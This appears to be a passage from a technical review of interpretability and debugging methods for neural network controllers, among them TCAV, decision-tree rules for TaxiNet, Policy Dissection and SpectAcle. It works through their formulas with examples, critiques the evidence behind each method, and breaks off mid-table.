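S(x) = ∇F(a(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of test images for which S(x) is positive.

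Suppose a driving network has a layer with two units, a and b, and

brake = 0.4a + 0.4 × max(0, b − 1)

A classifier trained to recognise pedestrians gives a weight of 3 to a and −4 to b. Dividing the weight vector (3, −4) by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, −0.8). When b is below 1, the gradient is (0.4, 0) and S is 0.24, so a small step towards "pedestrian" increases braking. When b is above 1, the gradient is (0.4, 0.4) and S is 0.24 − 0.32 = −0.08, so the same step reduces braking. If b is below 1 in three of four test images, the score is 0.75.

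The score depends only on signs, so it would still be 0.75 if both braking weights were a thousand times smaller. A score of 0 is ambiguous, because the concept may have no effect or may always reduce the output. If the rest of the network is linear, the gradient is the same for every image, so the score is either 0 or 1, and even a random direction would score 1 about half the time.

### Adding uncertainty for robots

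With few examples and many units, many boundaries separate the two groups equally well, and each has its own direction. Sagar, Taparia and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making*, address this with BaTCAVe, a Bayesian version of TCAV. It estimates a probability distribution over directions, draws R of them, and averages their scores over P test images:

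s̄ = (1/RP) Σₚ Σᵣ 1[∇F(a(xₚ)) · vᵣ > 0]

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation of the score measures how much the explanation depends on the choice of direction. Sagar and colleagues advise discarding a result if the classifier cannot recognise the concept in new examples. If the classifier can recognise it but the standard deviation is large, several explanations fit the data.

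Robots often output continuous commands instead of classes, so the user also specifies which actions to explain, such as an arm moving down with its gripper open. In one test, a simulated arm lifted a cube using position readings instead of a camera. For upward movements, the gripper's position scored 0.99 (standard deviation 0.04) and its orientation scored 0.42 (standard deviation 0.49). A score between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so we can learn almost nothing about orientation from the second result.

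The most instructive test used a JetBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Sagar and colleagues trained its network on 175 images with an orange box in the way and 175 without, until it classified every validation image correctly. They described the network and the images to 20 engineering students, many of whom guessed that the network had learned to recognise orange, but BaTCAVe gave a higher score to darkness than to orange. When the researchers gradually changed the box's brightness, the network's confidence changed too. Retraining only the last layer instead of the whole network made orange more prominent relative to darkness, as they had intended.

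The brightness test is the strongest part of this evidence because the researchers changed the image and observed the output. The comparison of scores is weaker because they contrasted dark images with light ones, but orange images with images of randomly coloured pixels. The orange direction may partly distinguish smooth surfaces from noise. Repainting a box in another colour of equal brightness would have tested the role of orange more directly.

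Sagar and colleagues also used BaTCAVe to choose which part of a network to improve. They trained a network to drive a simulated car and tested the concept "black shades", which roughly corresponds to the road. For sharp steering in one direction, the concept's score was 0 at the last convolutional layer and 0.822 at the last fully connected layer. They concluded that the errors did not originate in the convolutional layers and that the later layers needed more training.

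That conclusion does not follow from the scores. A score of 0 could mean that moving towards "black shades" in the convolutional layer consistently reduced the steering output, which would be a strong effect. Neither score measures a difference between good and bad decisions. To locate the fault, the researchers would have had to change or retrain each part separately and see which change improved the driving.

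### Rules over TaxiNet's units

A concept direction can spread over every unit in a layer, whereas a decision tree produces rules that refer to individual units. The tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the activations, each chosen to separate the labelled groups as well as possible. Each path through the tree is a rule.

Prophecy, a tool for finding such rules, initially uses only two labels: whether the network's output met a requirement or not. Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues, in *Case Study*, applied it to the 24-layer version of TaxiNet. They recorded which units in the fully connected layers were on (above zero) or off for 13,885 images. One of the resulting rules for the first of these layers is

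off(53) ∧ off(33) ∧ off(71) ∧ off(64) ∧ off(67) ⇒ |y − y*| ≤ 1 metre

Here ∧ means "and", y is the estimated distance from the centreline, and y* is the true distance. If all five units are off, the estimate should be within a metre of the true distance. This held for all 1,792 images that met the rule's condition. The number of images that meet the condition is called the rule's support.

The rule does not contain a concept, so Kadron and colleagues looked for one with GradCAM++, a saliency method related to GradCAM. They traced the units in the rule, rather than the final output, back to the image. The resulting map highlighted the area between the plane's nose and the centreline, whereas a map for the output highlighted most of the image. For a rule that predicted errors, the maps highlighted a blue line in one set of images and nothing in another. The researchers suggested that the blue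 line had interfered with the estimate, but they would have needed to remove it from the images to confirm this.

The rules worked fairly well on 2,777 other images. At least 70 per cent of the images that satisfied the best rules for errors led to errors, and the rules for correct estimates did better. Kadron and colleagues could not prove that any rule for TaxiNet always holds, because the network was too complex for the available verification software. They obtained some proofs for TinyNet, a much smaller network that takes in images of 16 by 8 pixels. For 33 of 111 image sequences, they proved that any image that lay in a region around the sequence and satisfied the rule would produce an estimate within 10 metres of the centreline. These proofs limit the network's output without showing what the units mean.

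### Rules for named concepts

Feature-guided analysis replaces the labels "correct" and "incorrect" with named concepts. Its developers applied it to TaxiNet, using 450 images labelled for concepts such as "shadow present" and "centre line absent". Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) also report these results in their replication, *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*.

For each concept, the method builds a decision tree from the activations and keeps only paths that end in a group of training images that all have the same label. It then picks the path that covers the most images. To illustrate, Formica and colleagues show a tree in which unit 15 of the second layer is at most 0.68 and unit 9 is at most 0.34. The 212 training images that satisfy both conditions all contain the concept, so the rule is

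N₂,₁₅ ≤ 0.68 ∧ N₂,₉ ≤ 0.34 ⇒ present

Two measures describe how well such a rule works on new images. Precision is the share of the images satisfying the rule that also have the concept. Recall is the share of the images with the concept that also satisfy the rule. If 100 images contain a shadow and a rule picks out 75 images, 69 of them with a shadow, its precision is 92 per cent and its recall is 69 per cent. Precision on the training images is always 100 per cent because of how the method selects its rules.

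Recall on TaxiNet's training images ranged from 40.0 to 97.8 per cent across the twelve rules. The table shows eight of them.

| Concept | Training recall | Test precision | Test recall | Conditions in rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre line present | 92.0% | 93.0% | 100.0% | 4 |
| Centre line absent | 40.0% | 100.0% | 12.0% | 2 |
| Shadow present | 86.0% | 100.0% | 69.2% | 3 |
| Shadow absent | 94.5% | 97.0% | 100.0% | 3 |
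| Light skid marks | 97.8% | 93.4% | 95.0% | 4 |
| No skid marks | 60.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2 |
| Plane on the centre line | 45.0% | 13.5% | 45.5% | 6 |
| Heading towards the centre line | 83.0% | 73.9% | 16.5% | 7 |

The shadow rule is encouraging because its three conditions on activations found more than two-thirds of the test images with shadows and raised no false alarms. TaxiNet therefore encodes shadows in its fully connected layers, although nobody trained it to detect them. The rule for a missing centre line also raised no false alarms, but it missed 88 per cent of the cases.

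The rule for "plane on the centre line" was wrong in more than 86 per cent of the test images that satisfied it, though it had been right for every training image. A tree that can choose among many units and thresholds will easily find conditions that fit a few hundred images by chance. The 0 per cent for "no skid marks" is even less informative because, according to Formica and colleagues, only five training images satisfied that rule and the test set probably contained very few images without skid marks. They left this rule out of their precision comparison.

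High precision and recall can also mislead. If 93 per cent of the test images show a centre line, a rule that every image satisfies will have 93 per cent precision and 100 per cent recall, the same figures as in the table. Engineers therefore need to compare a rule's precision with the proportion of test images that show the concept.

### Do the rules hold up on other networks?

In their replication, Formica and colleagues could not use TaxiNet, which belongs to Boeing, or the original code, which is not public. They wrote their own version of the code and applied it to networks that classify handwritten digits and microscope images of three types of lymphoma. Average test precision was 99.6 per cent for digits and 99.4 per cent for lymphoma, compared with 76.7 per cent for TaxiNet. Average test recall was 60.3 per cent for digits and 46.1 per cent for lymphoma, compared with 61.9 per cent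 for TaxiNet.

The higher precision probably comes largely from the choice of concepts. "Digit 1" is an output the digit network was trained to produce, so the layers near its output should separate it cleanly from other digits, whereas a shadow is not one of TaxiNet's outputs. In the lymphoma data, the labels for individual image patches came from an earlier network's confident classifications. The replication tested a network of the same design, so the rules may have partly predicted the network's own outputs.

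Concepts that combined several digits were harder to capture. The rule for "digit 1" found 90 per cent of the test cases, but the rule for digits with a straight line (1, 4 and 7) found only 29 per cent. A tree may put each of the three digits in a separate group, and the method keeps only one group. The network might still represent all the examples that the rule misses.

Recall also depended on the network. Across three digit networks with different architectures, average test recall ranged from 60 to 82 per cent. Training one lymphoma network on five different selections of the data changed recall by up to 22.6 percentage points. An engineer who retrains a controller to fix a fault will probably need to find and test the rules again.

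In a later paper, *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026) tried to raise recall by combining up to ten rules for the same concept with "or". An image can follow only one path through a decision tree, so no image satisfies two of the rules, and the recall of the combination is the sum of their recalls. For the digit network with the lowest recall, average recall on test images rose from 59.6 to 85.3 per cent, and precision fell by less than one percentage point.

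A single rule for this network had about 20 conditions on average, but combining rules to reach at least 95 per cent recall on the training images took about 780 conditions. The rules came from layers with at most 128 units, so a rule that long can detect the concept but hardly narrows down where the network encodes it. Formica and colleagues have not tested the combined rules on TaxiNet.

### Rules as run-time alarms

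A rule can be useful even if nobody knows what its units mean. Păsăreanu and colleagues rejected unreliable images at run time using rules that predict TaxiNet's errors. They derived the rules from 5,554 images, counting an estimate as an error if it was off by more than a metre or 5 degrees. One rule had eight conditions and covered 755 images, all of which led to errors. Checking the rule takes little time because the network calculates the activations anyway.

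The alarm rejected 1,983 of 11,108 images. The network put the plane's heading in the correct one of three classes for 76 per cent of the accepted images, compared with 70 per cent without the alarm. The average heading error fell from 7.9 to 6.4 degrees. By the published counts, the alarm rejected 1,143 of the 3,333 images whose heading the network misclassified, about a third. It also rejected 840 images whose heading was classified correctly, though some of those may have had other errors.

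Whether the alarm makes the plane safer depends on what happens after a rejection. In the model of Păsăreanu and colleagues, the system takes another picture, and gives up after ten rejections in a row. Each picture has an independent 17.9 per cent chance of rejection in this model, so the system almost never gives up. But Kadron and colleagues found that up to 65 successive images could satisfy the same rule for errors. If whatever triggers the alarm stays in view, another picture will probably trigger it again, and the plane will need a safe way to stop.

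### Using a vision-language model instead of hand labels

Labelling images by hand takes time, and the engineer has to think of the right concepts in advance. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) replaced the hand labels with CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns images and text into lists of numbers in the same space, so a picture of a truck is close to the words "an image of a truck". An engineer can check a picture for wheels by measuring how close it is to captions that mention wheels.

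The researchers studied a network that sorts pictures into ten classes, such as trucks, ships and frogs. They divided it into an encoder, which turns the image into 512 activations, and a head, which turns those activations into a class. They then fitted a linear translation from the encoder's activations to CLIP's space:

translated activations = Mz + d

where z is the encoder's output and M and d are fitted so that the result comes as close as possible to CLIP's own numbers for the same image.

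When the network misclassifies a picture, the method has CLIP classify it from the translated activations. If CLIP is correct, the encoder has apparently preserved the necessary information, so the method attributes the error to the head. Otherwise, it attributes the error to the encoder. The test needs pictures that CLIP classifies correctly by itself, which it did for 145 of the 163 pictures the network misclassified. The method attributed 61 of these errors to the encoder and 84 to the head.

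To check the method, Hu and colleagues planted faults by giving a few units random weights. When the faults were spread throughout the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. When they were in the head, it attributed 4,571 errors to the head and 101 to the encoder. It did much worse when the fault was in a single block of the encoder, wrongly attributing 3,064 of 4,247 errors to the head. The method can detect widespread damage but cannot yet identify which layer contains a fault.

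The natural errors are harder to interpret than the planted ones. Comparing translated activations with captions amounts to applying another linear classifier to the encoder's output. A "head error" therefore means that a different linear classifier would have labelled the picture correctly from the same activations. Two good classifiers often give different labels to borderline pictures, so some of the 84 errors may not indicate a fault in the head.

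To find which concepts went wrong, the researchers also checked whether a relevant concept was closer than an irrelevant one for each picture. For a truck, for example, "wheels" should be closer than "tail". Several comparisons involving wheels or text failed much more often in misclassified trucks with encoder errors than in correctly classified trucks. This result might help in choosing which pictures to add to the training data, but it came from only eight trucks.

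They also tried using the comparisons as a run-time alarm for misclassified pictures. The reported share caught is at least 50 per cent in every class but 16.3 per cent overall, and these figures cannot both be right.

Although this network was not a controller, engineers could use a similar test on TaxiNet. They could train a new final layer to estimate the plane's position from the convolutional layers' activations, then test it on new images with shadows. If it worked where TaxiNet failed, the convolutional layers would have preserved the position, and engineers should look for the fault in the later layers.

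### Why a readable concept may not be used

The TaxiNet rules don't show that the network uses the units in them to represent the concepts. A tree selects units that separate the labelled images, regardless of their effect on the output. It also stops once it has separated the images, so it may leave out other units that carry the same information. Setting the units in the shadow rule to the values they usually have without a shadow might leave the output unchanged, even if the shadow causes the error.

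TCAV seems to avoid this problem because it measures the effect on the output, but it can also give a high score to an unused concept. Suppose one unit, p, responds to both shadow and brightness, and another, q, responds only to brightness:

p = shadow + brightness

q = brightness

The best way to detect the shadow is to subtract q from p, so the concept direction is (0.71, −0.71). If the steering correction is 1 − 0.5q, its gradient is (0, −0.5), so S is 0.35 for every image and the TCAV score is 1. Yet adding a shadow changes only p, which has no effect on the steering. The classifier used q to cancel out brightness, so the score reflects the effect of q rather than an effect of the shadow.

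A better direction in this case is the difference between the average activations with and without the shadow. If average brightness is the same in both groups, this difference is (1, 0), and S is correctly zero. The "cheese vector" in the maze study was such a difference, and subtracting it from the activations tested whether the network used the concept more directly than a gradient would.

### Controls and correlated labels

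Before testing whether a network uses a concept, engineers should check that the match between a unit and the concept is not due to chance. With thousands of units and many concepts, some units will match some labels by luck. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) shuffles the labels among the examples and repeats the search many times. A match counts only if the shuffled labels rarely produce one as strong anywhere in the search.

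They measure a match in two ways. Saliency, which here has nothing to do with pixels, is the strength of the statistical association between a unit's activation and a concept, on a scale from 0 to 1. Selectivity is the share of the unit's total saliency that belongs to that concept:

selectivity = saliency for this concept ÷ sum of saliencies for all concepts

Knauer and colleagues applied both measures to TabPFN, a network for tables of data, which they used to predict outcomes for emergency patients. The concepts were diagnoses, and fewer than 1 per cent of the 4,608 units they examined passed the test on both measures. The result may differ for controllers, but it shows that an engineer might have to discard many apparent matches.

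Shuffling does not protect against correlated labels, because it breaks the unit's association with every concept at once. Suppose a unit in a cruise controller has a saliency of 0.3 for both the gap and speed, which tend to rise and fall together in steady traffic. Both associations would pass a shuffling test. If both concepts are on the list, the unit's selectivity for the gap is 0.5. If the engineer did not think to include speed, the selectivity is 1, and the unit appears to represent the gap alone.

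The JetBot's training images had the same problem, since the box was both orange and darker than its surroundings. Photographs of a pale orange box and a dark blue one would have separated the two concepts, because each box has only one of the properties, whereas more photographs of the original box would not have helped. TaxiNet's runway images also have this problem, because the plane's shadow enters them only after noon. A classifier trained on ordinary images with and without the shadow might learn to recognise afternoon light instead.

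A simulator can remove this correlation. Fremont and colleagues switched off the shadows in their flight simulator, so they could in principle have produced pairs of images that differed only in the shadow. The difference in activations within each pair would show which units the shadow affects. An engineer could then run the network on the image with the shadow and replace some units' activations with those from the image without it, starting with the units in the shadow rule. If this corrected the position estimate, and doing the same to an equal number of other units did not, that would be good evidence that the shadow misleads the network through the units in the rule.

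## Can units be matched to speed, heading and other quantities of motion?

A simulator records a vehicle's speed, heading and position at every time step, so these don't need labelling by hand, as shadows and skid marks do. An engineer can look for units whose activations vary with these quantities over a whole run. She can then hold such a unit at a new value and see whether the motion changes.

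### Matching units by their rhythm

Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*. They were inspired by experiments in which electrical stimulation of the motor cortex made primates perform whole movements. Policy Dissection works on a trained controller without changing its weights.

The researchers run the controller for five episodes and record every unit's activation and every quantity of motion. They cut each recording into overlapping windows of 64 time steps and calculate how strongly it oscillates at each frequency, from slow to fast. The result is a spectrogram, SG, a table of the signal's power at each time and frequency. The discrepancy between a unit z and a quantity s is

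D(z, s) = ‖SG(z) − SG(s)‖₂

The discrepancy is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. For each quantity, the method picks the unit with the smallest average discrepancy.

Suppose a car's speed has a power of 9 at a low frequency and 1 at a high one. Unit A has powers of 8 and 1, so its discrepancy is 1. Unit B has powers of 2 and 7, so its discrepancy is √(7² + 6²), or about 9.2, and the method picks A. The formula does not rescale the signals, so the discrepancy also depends on their size. If B's activation had been exactly half the speed at every moment, and so perfectly correlated with it, its powers would have been 2.25 and 0.25. Its discrepancy would have been about 6.8, and the method would still have picked A.

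A spectrogram contains no information about timing within a cycle, so a unit that peaks when the speed is lowest can match as well as one that peaks with it. To find the sign, the researchers take the frequency at which the quantity has the most power and measure the average phase difference p between the two signals there. They then hold the unit at the value

v = c × (1 − |2p|/π)

If the signals rise and fall together, p is 0 and the bracketed term is 1. If they are half a cycle apart, p is π and the term is −1, so a negative value should raise the speed. The researchers usually choose the size c by trying several values and watching the result.

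This rule could fail under Li and colleagues' own assumption that holding a speed unit at a fixed value produces a steady acceleration. When speed oscillates, acceleration peaks a quarter of a cycle before speed does, so a unit that set the acceleration directly would have a p of π/2. The bracket would then be zero, and the method would hold the unit at zero whatever the value of c. Real units may not follow this pattern exactly, but testing a sign is safer than inferring it from the phase. *RoboIRS* (2026), which describes a way to steer general-purpose robot controllers, recommends testing one sign and trying the other if performance steadily falls.

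### Driving with a few key presses

Li and colleagues trained driving networks in a simulator on 50 maps with about two other cars each and no obstacles. They then tested the networks on 20 new maps with about six cars each, plus traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. The networks received distance readings and the car's own state instead of camera images. Using Policy Dissection, they found one unit for speed and one for the distance to the side of the road, and assigned them to keys for braking and changing lanes.

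Five people with driving licences then helped the networks. In one condition, they took over the steering and throttle when they saw trouble. In the other, they only pressed a key to activate a unit. The table shows the results for networks trained with PPO and SAC, two standard trial-and-error learning methods. Each collision adds to the cost.

| Driver | Steps with human input | Cost per run | Runs completed |
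|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 405.6 | 0.47 | 95% |
| PPO network alone | none | 3.37 | 75% |
| PPO, person takes the wheel | 30.6 | 0.32 | 92% |
| PPO, person activates units | 2.6 | 0.05 | 95% |
| SAC network alone | none | 5.75 | 75% |
| SAC, person takes the wheel | 26.5 | 0.42 | 90% |
| SAC, person activates units | 2.9 | 0.80 | 95% |

Most of the gain came from the people, who noticed the obstacles and decided when to brake. Taking the wheel raised the PPO network's success by 17 points without changing any unit, and activating units added another 3, which is less than one map in 20. Activating units was a convenient way to carry out the people's decisions. It was also safer than taking the wheel in the PPO network, but in the SAC network it led to a higher cost.

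The figure of 2.6 steps also understates the human input, because it counts only the steps at which someone pressed a key. The unit stays at its new value until a set time passes or the person presses another key. A fairer comparison would have given people two keys that triggered hand-written braking and lane-changing code. If they had done as well with those keys, the hidden units would have offered no practical advantage.

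Li and colleagues also conclude that the method is "invariant to the network architectures and RL algorithms". The evidence on algorithms is that PPO and SAC gave similar results. The evidence on architecture comes from only two variants of the PPO network. The original had two layers of 256 units and an activation function (tanh) that gives values between −1 and 1. One variant had six layers of 128 units, and the other used an activation function (ReLU) that replaces negative sums with zero. With human help, the variants completed 90 and 88 per cent of runs, but people pressed keys for nearly twice as many steps as with the original.

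The study gives no results for either variant without human help, so readers can't calculate how much the units improved them. Both variants are also fully connected networks with the same inputs. The researchers list convolutional networks as future work, so the claim covers little more than differences in depth and activation function within one kind of network.

### Legged robots

The same method produced movements that training had not rewarded. Cassie, a simulated two-legged robot, had learned only to move forward, but it could crouch, jump and do a backflip when the researchers activated the right units. The backflip needed three units, matched to height, pitch and the force at the knee. The researchers chose by hand which units to combine and when the backflip should end. They demonstrated these movements but gave no success rates.

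One test used a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk over bumpy ground. It sensed only its own joints and posture, so it could not see the trees in the test forest. Alone, it covered 6.55 metres on average. When people watched the robot and used its turning and speed units to guide it, it covered 16.94 metres. A robot with a camera, trained in the forest itself, covered 18.64 metres. Because people supplied the first robot's sight, the comparison reflects the value of seeing trees more than the value of the units. Some participants found the robot harder to help than the car, because a stop command at the wrong moment on a slope could tip it over.

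The best evidence for the method comes from a test without a person, on another four-legged robot, ANYmal, which had learned to turn at a rate given as an input. The researchers made it follow a changing heading with a simple feedback rule that corrected the measured heading error. The rule acted either through the ordinary turning input or, with that input set to zero, through the unit matched to turning. The precision was comparable, but the robot responded slightly later when the rule acted on the unit.

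This shows that the unit can control turning. But this is an easy case, because the network had trained with a turning command and had to pass it on to the legs. Feedback also hides a lot of imprecision, because the rule can keep adjusting the unit until the error disappears, as long as the unit turns the robot in a consistent direction.

### Would another unit have worked as well?

Some unit will always have the smallest discrepancy, even if no unit is related to the quantity. The driving network had 512 units, so a fairly close match could arise by chance. The problem is worse for walking robots, because speed, height and joint angles all repeat with each stride and share much of their rhythm. A good control, which Li and colleagues do not report, would be to hold randomly chosen units at similar values and measure how much the speed changes.

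They also report that the discrepancy between the speed unit and the speed fell during training as the network's success rate rose, and they infer that the unit gradually specialised. But they selected that unit because its discrepancy was small at the end of training. A unit chosen this way will usually have matched less well earlier, whether or not it has a special role.

Random controls, like those Bush and colleagues used in Sokoban, can change a conclusion. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) used five random edits as controls for each edit selected to stop a language model from repeating itself. In several models, the selected edit beat all five. In one setting, though, the selected edit left 1 of 48 texts looping, and four of the five random edits did at least as well.

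Another possible control is an untrained network. If an untrained driving network also contained units that closely matched the speed, a close match in the trained one would be weak evidence that training had produced it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, which studied networks with memory that repeatedly solved the same maze or game. The trained networks' internal states settled into a closed loop and returned to it after a disturbance. In networks with random weights, small disturbances grew instead, so the stable loops were a product of training.

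Policy Dissection matches a unit by how it varies but intervenes by holding it constant, and the matching step doesn't measure what a constant value does. An engineer with a simulator could skip the match, hold each of the 512 units at a high and a low value for a few seconds, and rank them by the change in speed. Comparing that ranking with the spectrogram ranking would show whether the rhythm helps at all in finding units that affect speed.

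*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changes the state instead of the unit. In a simulated lunar lander, one unit was active when the craft was on the right. Moving the craft to the left switched the unit off, and the network fired a different engine. This confirms the unit's label, but the move also changed the input to every other unit, so it does not show that this unit caused the change of engine.

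### Does each neuron follow one kind of behaviour?

Policy Dissection assumes that each quantity has its own unit. *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (2022) tried to measure how far that is true. Wang, Xiao and colleagues trained a decision tree for each neuron in one layer to predict the neuron's activation from the robot's physical state. The trees produced rules such as "the pendulum is left of upright and swinging right", and the rules from all the trees were treated as the network's list of behaviours.

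Their most useful score compares the two neurons that carry the most information about a rule. Mutual information, I, measures how far knowing a neuron's activation reduces the uncertainty about whether the rule applies. The entropy H is the total uncertainty. The gap for one rule is

gap = (I of the best neuron − I of the second best) / H

If a rule applies half the time, its entropy H is 1 bit. If the most informative neuron carries 0.8 bits about the rule and the next most informative carries 0.3, the gap is 0.5. If both carry 0.8, the gap is 0 because the two neurons share the behaviour. The full score corrects for overlapping rules and averages over all of them.

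Wang and colleagues compared six small architectures on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, making a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah run, and driving from camera images.

| Architecture | Pendulum | Running | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| GRU | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| LSTM | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| CfC | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
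| Neural circuit policy | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

The neural circuit policy, the sparse worm-inspired design, had the highest score in every task. Its lead was large only in driving, and the score depends partly on the settings of the trees. When each rule for the pendulum had to cover at least a fifth of the data instead of a tenth, the fully connected network scored higher, 0.38 to 0.34. Each network's rules also come from its own neurons, so the six architectures were not scored on the same list of behaviours.

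Reading a rule back from a neuron's activation was unreliable too. In the neural circuit policy, only 47 to 60 per cent of the conditions inferred this way were true of the robot's actual state, depending on the task. In one study, ten people saw the driving network's camera image and the inferred rules, then guessed which of two steering angles the network would output. They were right 65 per cent of the time for the neural circuit policy and 60 per cent for the other networks, a difference within the variation between people.

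In the most informative experiment, reported in an appendix, Wang and colleagues removed the driving network's eight neurons one at a time and measured how much of the track the car covered without crashing.

| Neuron removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track covered | 24% | 7% | 9% | 100% | 97% | 29% | 3% | 100% |

Neurons 3 and 4 mainly followed the car's speed, and neuron 7 had no rule. The network evidently encoded speed in neurons that could be removed one at a time with almost no loss in performance. Each of the two speed neurons might have compensated for the loss of the other, and removing both together would have tested that. An engineer who matched units to speed in this network could have picked one that hardly mattered for keeping to the lane.

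Such a neuron can still be useful as a warning. One neuron in the running robot had an activation range whose rule described the start of a forward flip. When its activation fell into that range, the robot's reward was above average on the next step, because the flip threw it forward, but by the fourth step the reward was 5.0, compared with 6.7 otherwise. This does not establish that the neuron causes the flip.

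Motion quantities can also be spread over a whole layer. *SleepWalking* (2026) trained linear probes on entire layers of controllers for a humanoid and a four-legged robot. In the second hidden layer of the four-legged robot's controller, a probe explained 85 per cent of the variation in the direction of gravity relative to the body. For the terrain, probes recovered the controller's own estimates better than the true values. A probe for the true value of a step's edge did worse than always predicting the average. An engineer who compares units only with the simulator's true values could therefore miss a quantity that the controller represents inaccurately.

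### Replacing the person with a second network

More recent work automates the choice of when and how much to intervene. *Latent Activation Editing* (2025) detects unsafe activations in a controller for small drones and replaces them to reduce collisions. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026), Das, Chiu and colleagues trained a second network to make continuous adjustments to a similar controller, which flies eight drones past obstacles to their goals. Related methods adjust speed, as well as direction-like concepts such as "up", in much larger robot models.

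Das and colleagues edit learned features rather than individual units. To find these features, they train a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a layer's activations with a few features from a larger learned set. They then pick the features that correlate most consistently with velocity. At each time step, a second network multiplies each chosen feature by one number and adds another. It learns to choose these numbers by trial and error, with a reward for following a given velocity.

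Over 1,000 simulated environments, the average velocity error fell from 0.322 to 0.085 metres per second, and the share of runs without a collision stayed at about 99 per cent. Pushing the activations by a fixed amount along a single feature, the closest equivalent to holding one unit at a constant value, lowered the error only to 0.305. A network that learned to correct the rotor commands directly lowered it to 0.269, but its drones almost never reached their goals. In a separate task, flying in formation, passing the activations through the autoencoder without editing them changed almost nothing, so the gains did not come from the autoencoder itself.

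Das and colleagues did not try the same number of randomly chosen features, so it remains unclear how much the match with velocity mattered. Another of their experiments gives reason to doubt that it mattered much. They added surveillance cameras to the room and trained the second network to avoid them. The original controller had never encountered cameras and could not sense them, so no feature could represent one, and they chose features related to sideways motion, speed and clearance instead. The drones' exposure to the cameras still fell by about two-thirds. The second network received the camera positions and had learned which movements would help, so the edited features only had to affect the drones' motion.

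## Can the weights behind a failure be found?

A unit that tracks a car's speed may have had nothing to do with a crash. Engineers can also start from the crash, comparing failed runs with successful ones and looking for the weights that behaved differently before asking what those weights mean. Programmers have long used the same approach to find bugs in ordinary software.

### From lines of code to weights

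Different tests of a program run different lines of its code. *FairFLRep* (2025) explains that a line is suspicious if it runs in many of the tests that fail and few of those that pass. If 10 of 100 tests fail, and one line runs in nine of those 10 but only three of the 90 that pass, a programmer would look at that line first.

Every weight in a network takes part in every calculation, so researchers need a substitute for checking which lines of code ran. DeepFault, a tool for image classifiers, counts a unit as active if its activation exceeds a threshold. Arachne, another such tool, picks out weights that strongly influence the output and would also change the error a lot if adjusted. *RepTran* (2026) extends the idea to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. It compares how much a unit's activation varies across inputs the network gets right with how much it varies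 across those it gets wrong.

These tools all need wrong answers to be labelled. A single acceleration command has no correct answer, so SpectAcle, which Lyu and colleagues developed for controllers, labels whole runs as passing or failing and collects evidence from every command before the violation.

### How SpectAcle scores a weight

SpectAcle first calculates each weight's forward impact on each command:

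impact = | wh / Σ|wₘhₘ| × ∂c/∂u |

Here w is the weight, h is the activation it multiplies, and the sum covers all the weights into the same unit. The fraction is the weight's share of the unit's input. The second factor, ∂c/∂u, is the gradient of the command c with respect to the unit's activation u.

Suppose a unit receives 0.5 × 4 = 2 through one weight and −1 × 6 = −6 through another. Their shares are 0.25 and −0.75. If the gradient is 0.4, their forward impacts are 0.1 and 0.3.

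At each time step, SpectAcle ranks the weights in each layer by forward impact and treats the top k as active. For each weight, it then counts the active steps and the idle steps, separately for passing and failing runs. It ignores everything after a violation begins. Since this makes failing runs shorter, it scales up their counts to give each run equal influence.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two weights. It makes one passing run of four steps and one failing run that violates the specification at the third step. The forward impacts are:

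| | Passing run | Failing run |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.6, 1.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.3 |
| Weight 2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.9, 2.3 |

With k = 1, only the weight with the larger impact is active at each step. In the passing run, weight 2 is active once and idle three times. In the failing run, it is active at all three steps, which SpectAcle multiplies by 4/3 to get 4. Its counts are therefore (1, 3, 4, 0), and those of weight 1 are (3, 1, 0, 4). One of the five scoring formulas that Lyu and colleagues tried, called Jaccard, is

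suspicion = active in failing runs ÷ (active in failing runs + idle in failing runs + active in passing runs)

Weight 2 scores 4/(4 + 0 + 1) = 0.8, and weight 1 scores 0/(0 + 4 + 3) = 0.

A second version of SpectAcle gives more influence to steps near the violation. If the violation begins at time τ, a step at time t counts as

0.54 − 0.46 cos(πt/τ)

This rises from 0.08 at the start of the run to 1 when the violation begins.

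### Tests on planted faults

Lyu and colleagues tested SpectAcle on controllers with known faults. They started with 13 combinations of a controller and a specification, covering cruise control, an engine's fuel supply, a water tank and a steam condenser. The networks had between 18 and 675 weights, and each passed all of its 100 test runs. To create a fault, the researchers changed one weight at random and kept the result if between 10 and 90 per cent of the runs still passed. They planted up to five faults per network, producing 6,067 faulty versions.

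SpectAcle returns a shortlist of the most suspicious weights. The detection score is the share of planted faults that the shortlist contains, averaged as the list grows from zero to a fifth of all weights. Choosing weights at random would score 0.10. SpectAcle scored from about 0.14 to 0.62, depending on the system and settings. The false-discovery rate is the share of shortlisted weights that are healthy, averaged the same way. The table shows six of the 13 systems, using the setting that did best overall.

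| System | Weights | Detection | False discovery | False discovery, random choice | Lowest possible false discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, smaller | 200 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
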